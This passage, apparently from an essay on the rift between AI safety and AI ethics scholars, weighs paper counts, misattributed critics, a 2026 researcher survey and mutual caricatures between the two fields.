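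Safety and ethics researchers both study how to find out what people value and build it into AI, and both worry that benchmarks measure the wrong things. Some ethics papers now also deal with jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The charge that ethics scholars avoid technical work describes their field poorly, since they have written extensively on the mathematics of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. It better describes the people on either side who argue across the divide. None of the bridging papers or the 32 confrontational papers deals with robustness against attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

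These figures complicate the charge that extinction arguments go unanswered. Three-quarters of ethics papers don't mention safety research, so they don't dismiss it. Häggström's complaint was about scholars who do dismiss the risk, and they account for at most a few dozen papers in this collection. The complaint about attacks on motive is similarly limited. Gebru and Torres's paper is famous, but it is weak evidence about the other 1,775.

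Among the papers that try to bridge the two fields, 13 of the 38 from the safety side discuss public oversight, such as audits with enforceable standards, compared with one of the 21 from the ethics side. This is almost the reverse of what the charge would suggest. Ethics scholars write about audits mostly in papers written for other ethics scholars.

The remaining charges are harder to test this way. Critical discussion of the stories people tell about AI appears in about 9 of the confrontational papers and 14 of the bridging ones, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for it only in papers that engage with the other field. A scholar who calls chatbots useless without mentioning safety research would not appear in these counts. Neither study recorded party politics, so neither can show how partisan the field is.

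### Who counts as an ethics scholar

Much of the evidence for the charges comes from people who don't work in AI ethics. Häggström quotes Melanie Mitchell's "just science fiction" remark and calls her an AI ethicist, but she is a computer scientist best known for research on how people and machines draw analogies. He also calls Meredith Whittaker, who described existential risk as a ghost story, an AI ethicist. The label suits her better because she co-founded the AI Now Institute, but she now runs the organisation behind the messaging app Signal.

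Other examples come from people further from AI ethics. Steven Pinker, a psychologist, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, both doubted that AI could wipe out humanity. AI researchers wrote the Noema essay that raised similar doubts based on physical limits. The "spicy autocomplete" jibe comes from Cory Doctorow, who writes novels and essays about technology. Google engineers tuned the image generator that drew soldiers of the wrong race, and White House officials put equity and safety into the same executive order.

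A safety advocate can reply that ethics scholars influence such people. This is plainly true in some cases, since magazines borrowed the "stochastic parrot" metaphor from Bender and her co-authors, and Alondra Nelson worked in the White House. But influence has to be shown case by case, because an engineer at Google who adjusts an image generator, for example, may never have read a FAccT paper.

Even a critic who reads only real ethics scholars can get a skewed sample, because hostile papers are shared more widely. Suppose a safety researcher is 20 times as likely to come across any given confrontational ethics paper as any other ethics paper, because her colleagues send it around in annoyance. Only 1.48% of ethics papers are confrontational, but about 23% of those she sees would be. She could describe her own reading accurately and still be badly wrong about the field. The figure of 20 is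 invented, but a much lower one would also mislead her.

### What researchers say about being misunderstood

Some ethics scholars, including Margaret Mitchell, have said that critics misdescribe them. Mitchell's complaints concerned the "stochastic parrot" and Google's image generator. Bristow and colleagues report other complaints, including that safety advocates have dismissed ethics scholars' objections as arguments about status and have gloated over the press attention their own ideas received.

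A 2026 survey and interview study, *Studying People to Study AI*, gives a fuller view of how researchers see one another. Jessica Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants, which includes experiments, interviews and fieldwork. They grouped people by discipline instead of by camp: 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI in its social setting, 25 who work on governance and 10 who work on moral and other normative questions. Seventy-seven said they belonged to more than one of these groups.

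The survey asked researchers from several disciplines to rate four risks, including the loss of human skills, biased decisions and human extinction. The disciplines agreed closely on how serious each risk was. On average, they rated biased decisions and extinction as the more serious risks, and biased decisions as the more immediate of the two. The only clear difference was that governance researchers thought the risks were nearer. If most people who study AI's social effects considered extinction a fantasy, the disciplines' ratings should have differed much more.

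This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The conference's attendees are unlikely to despise either side, and critics like Timnit Gebru and Eliezer Yudkowsky probably stayed away.

The disciplines disagreed more about evidence. Researchers who study AI in its social setting rated studies with people as more useful than other methods. Technical researchers shared this preference much less and collaborated least with other disciplines. One interviewee who studies AI's social side said colleagues obsessed with scale don't see the point of small, careful studies, though "you can still learn a lot from 10 people". A technical researcher suspected that such evidence is easier to manipulate than numbers.

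Some of the doubts are reasonable. A policy manager at a non-profit called existing experiments on how people use AI "really methodologically poorly designed", and one technical researcher pointed out that companies update their models faster than anyone can test them on people. Studies with human participants can also be expensive. One researcher had to abandon one that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. A young safety researcher may skip interviews because she can't pay for them, and an ethics scholar may mistake that for contempt.

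Other obstacles were unrelated to the quality of the evidence. One technical researcher feared that if she ran studies with people, her colleagues would assume she did so because she is a woman, and wouldn't accept her as a theorist. Another suspected that the safety community is prejudiced against traditional academia. That doesn't fit well with Häggström's report that safety researchers hardly ever complain about ethics scholars, although both could be true if the prejudice leads safety researchers not to read them.

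A governance researcher said that even this conference leaned towards the safety side, because "the safety groups have money and presence". If so, ethics scholars who describe themselves as outsiders have some basis for it, at least at that meeting.

### The same mistake about safety researchers

Ethics scholars also caricature safety researchers. In the caricature that Bristow and colleagues describe, safety researchers care mainly about human extinction, treat it as a technical problem, believe the hype about AI, and are motivated by effective altruism and longtermism. They are also supposed to think that developers have some control over AI's effects, but that geopolitics and economic competition partly determine the future. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that critics sometimes treat every safety researcher as a committed longtermist, and sometimes accuse the field's founders of bad intentions.

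Most safety papers don't fit this picture. They address problems such as models that fail on unfamiliar data, attacks that fool classifiers, and robots that try dangerous actions while learning. Safety papers refer to ethics research more often than ethics papers refer to safety research, and a larger share of safety papers try to connect the two fields. Häggström has become less keen to argue from longtermism in public, and Shulman and Thornley's case for preventing catastrophes doesn't rely on it.

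The caricature is more accurate for the best-known safety advocates, many of whom came to the field through effective altruism and fear extinction above all. Ethics scholars mostly encounter safety research through these people's books, open letters and posts, so they generalise from a few prominent figures, as safety advocates do when they judge AI ethics by Gebru's tweets.

*Measuring the Machine* argues that it is simplistic to attribute the divide to money and competition alone, and unreasonable to assume that either camp is less ethical than the other. The two literatures may also be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that the wording of safety papers has become more like that of ethics papers over time, though they warn that researchers' use of AI writing tools may explain some of the recent resemblance.
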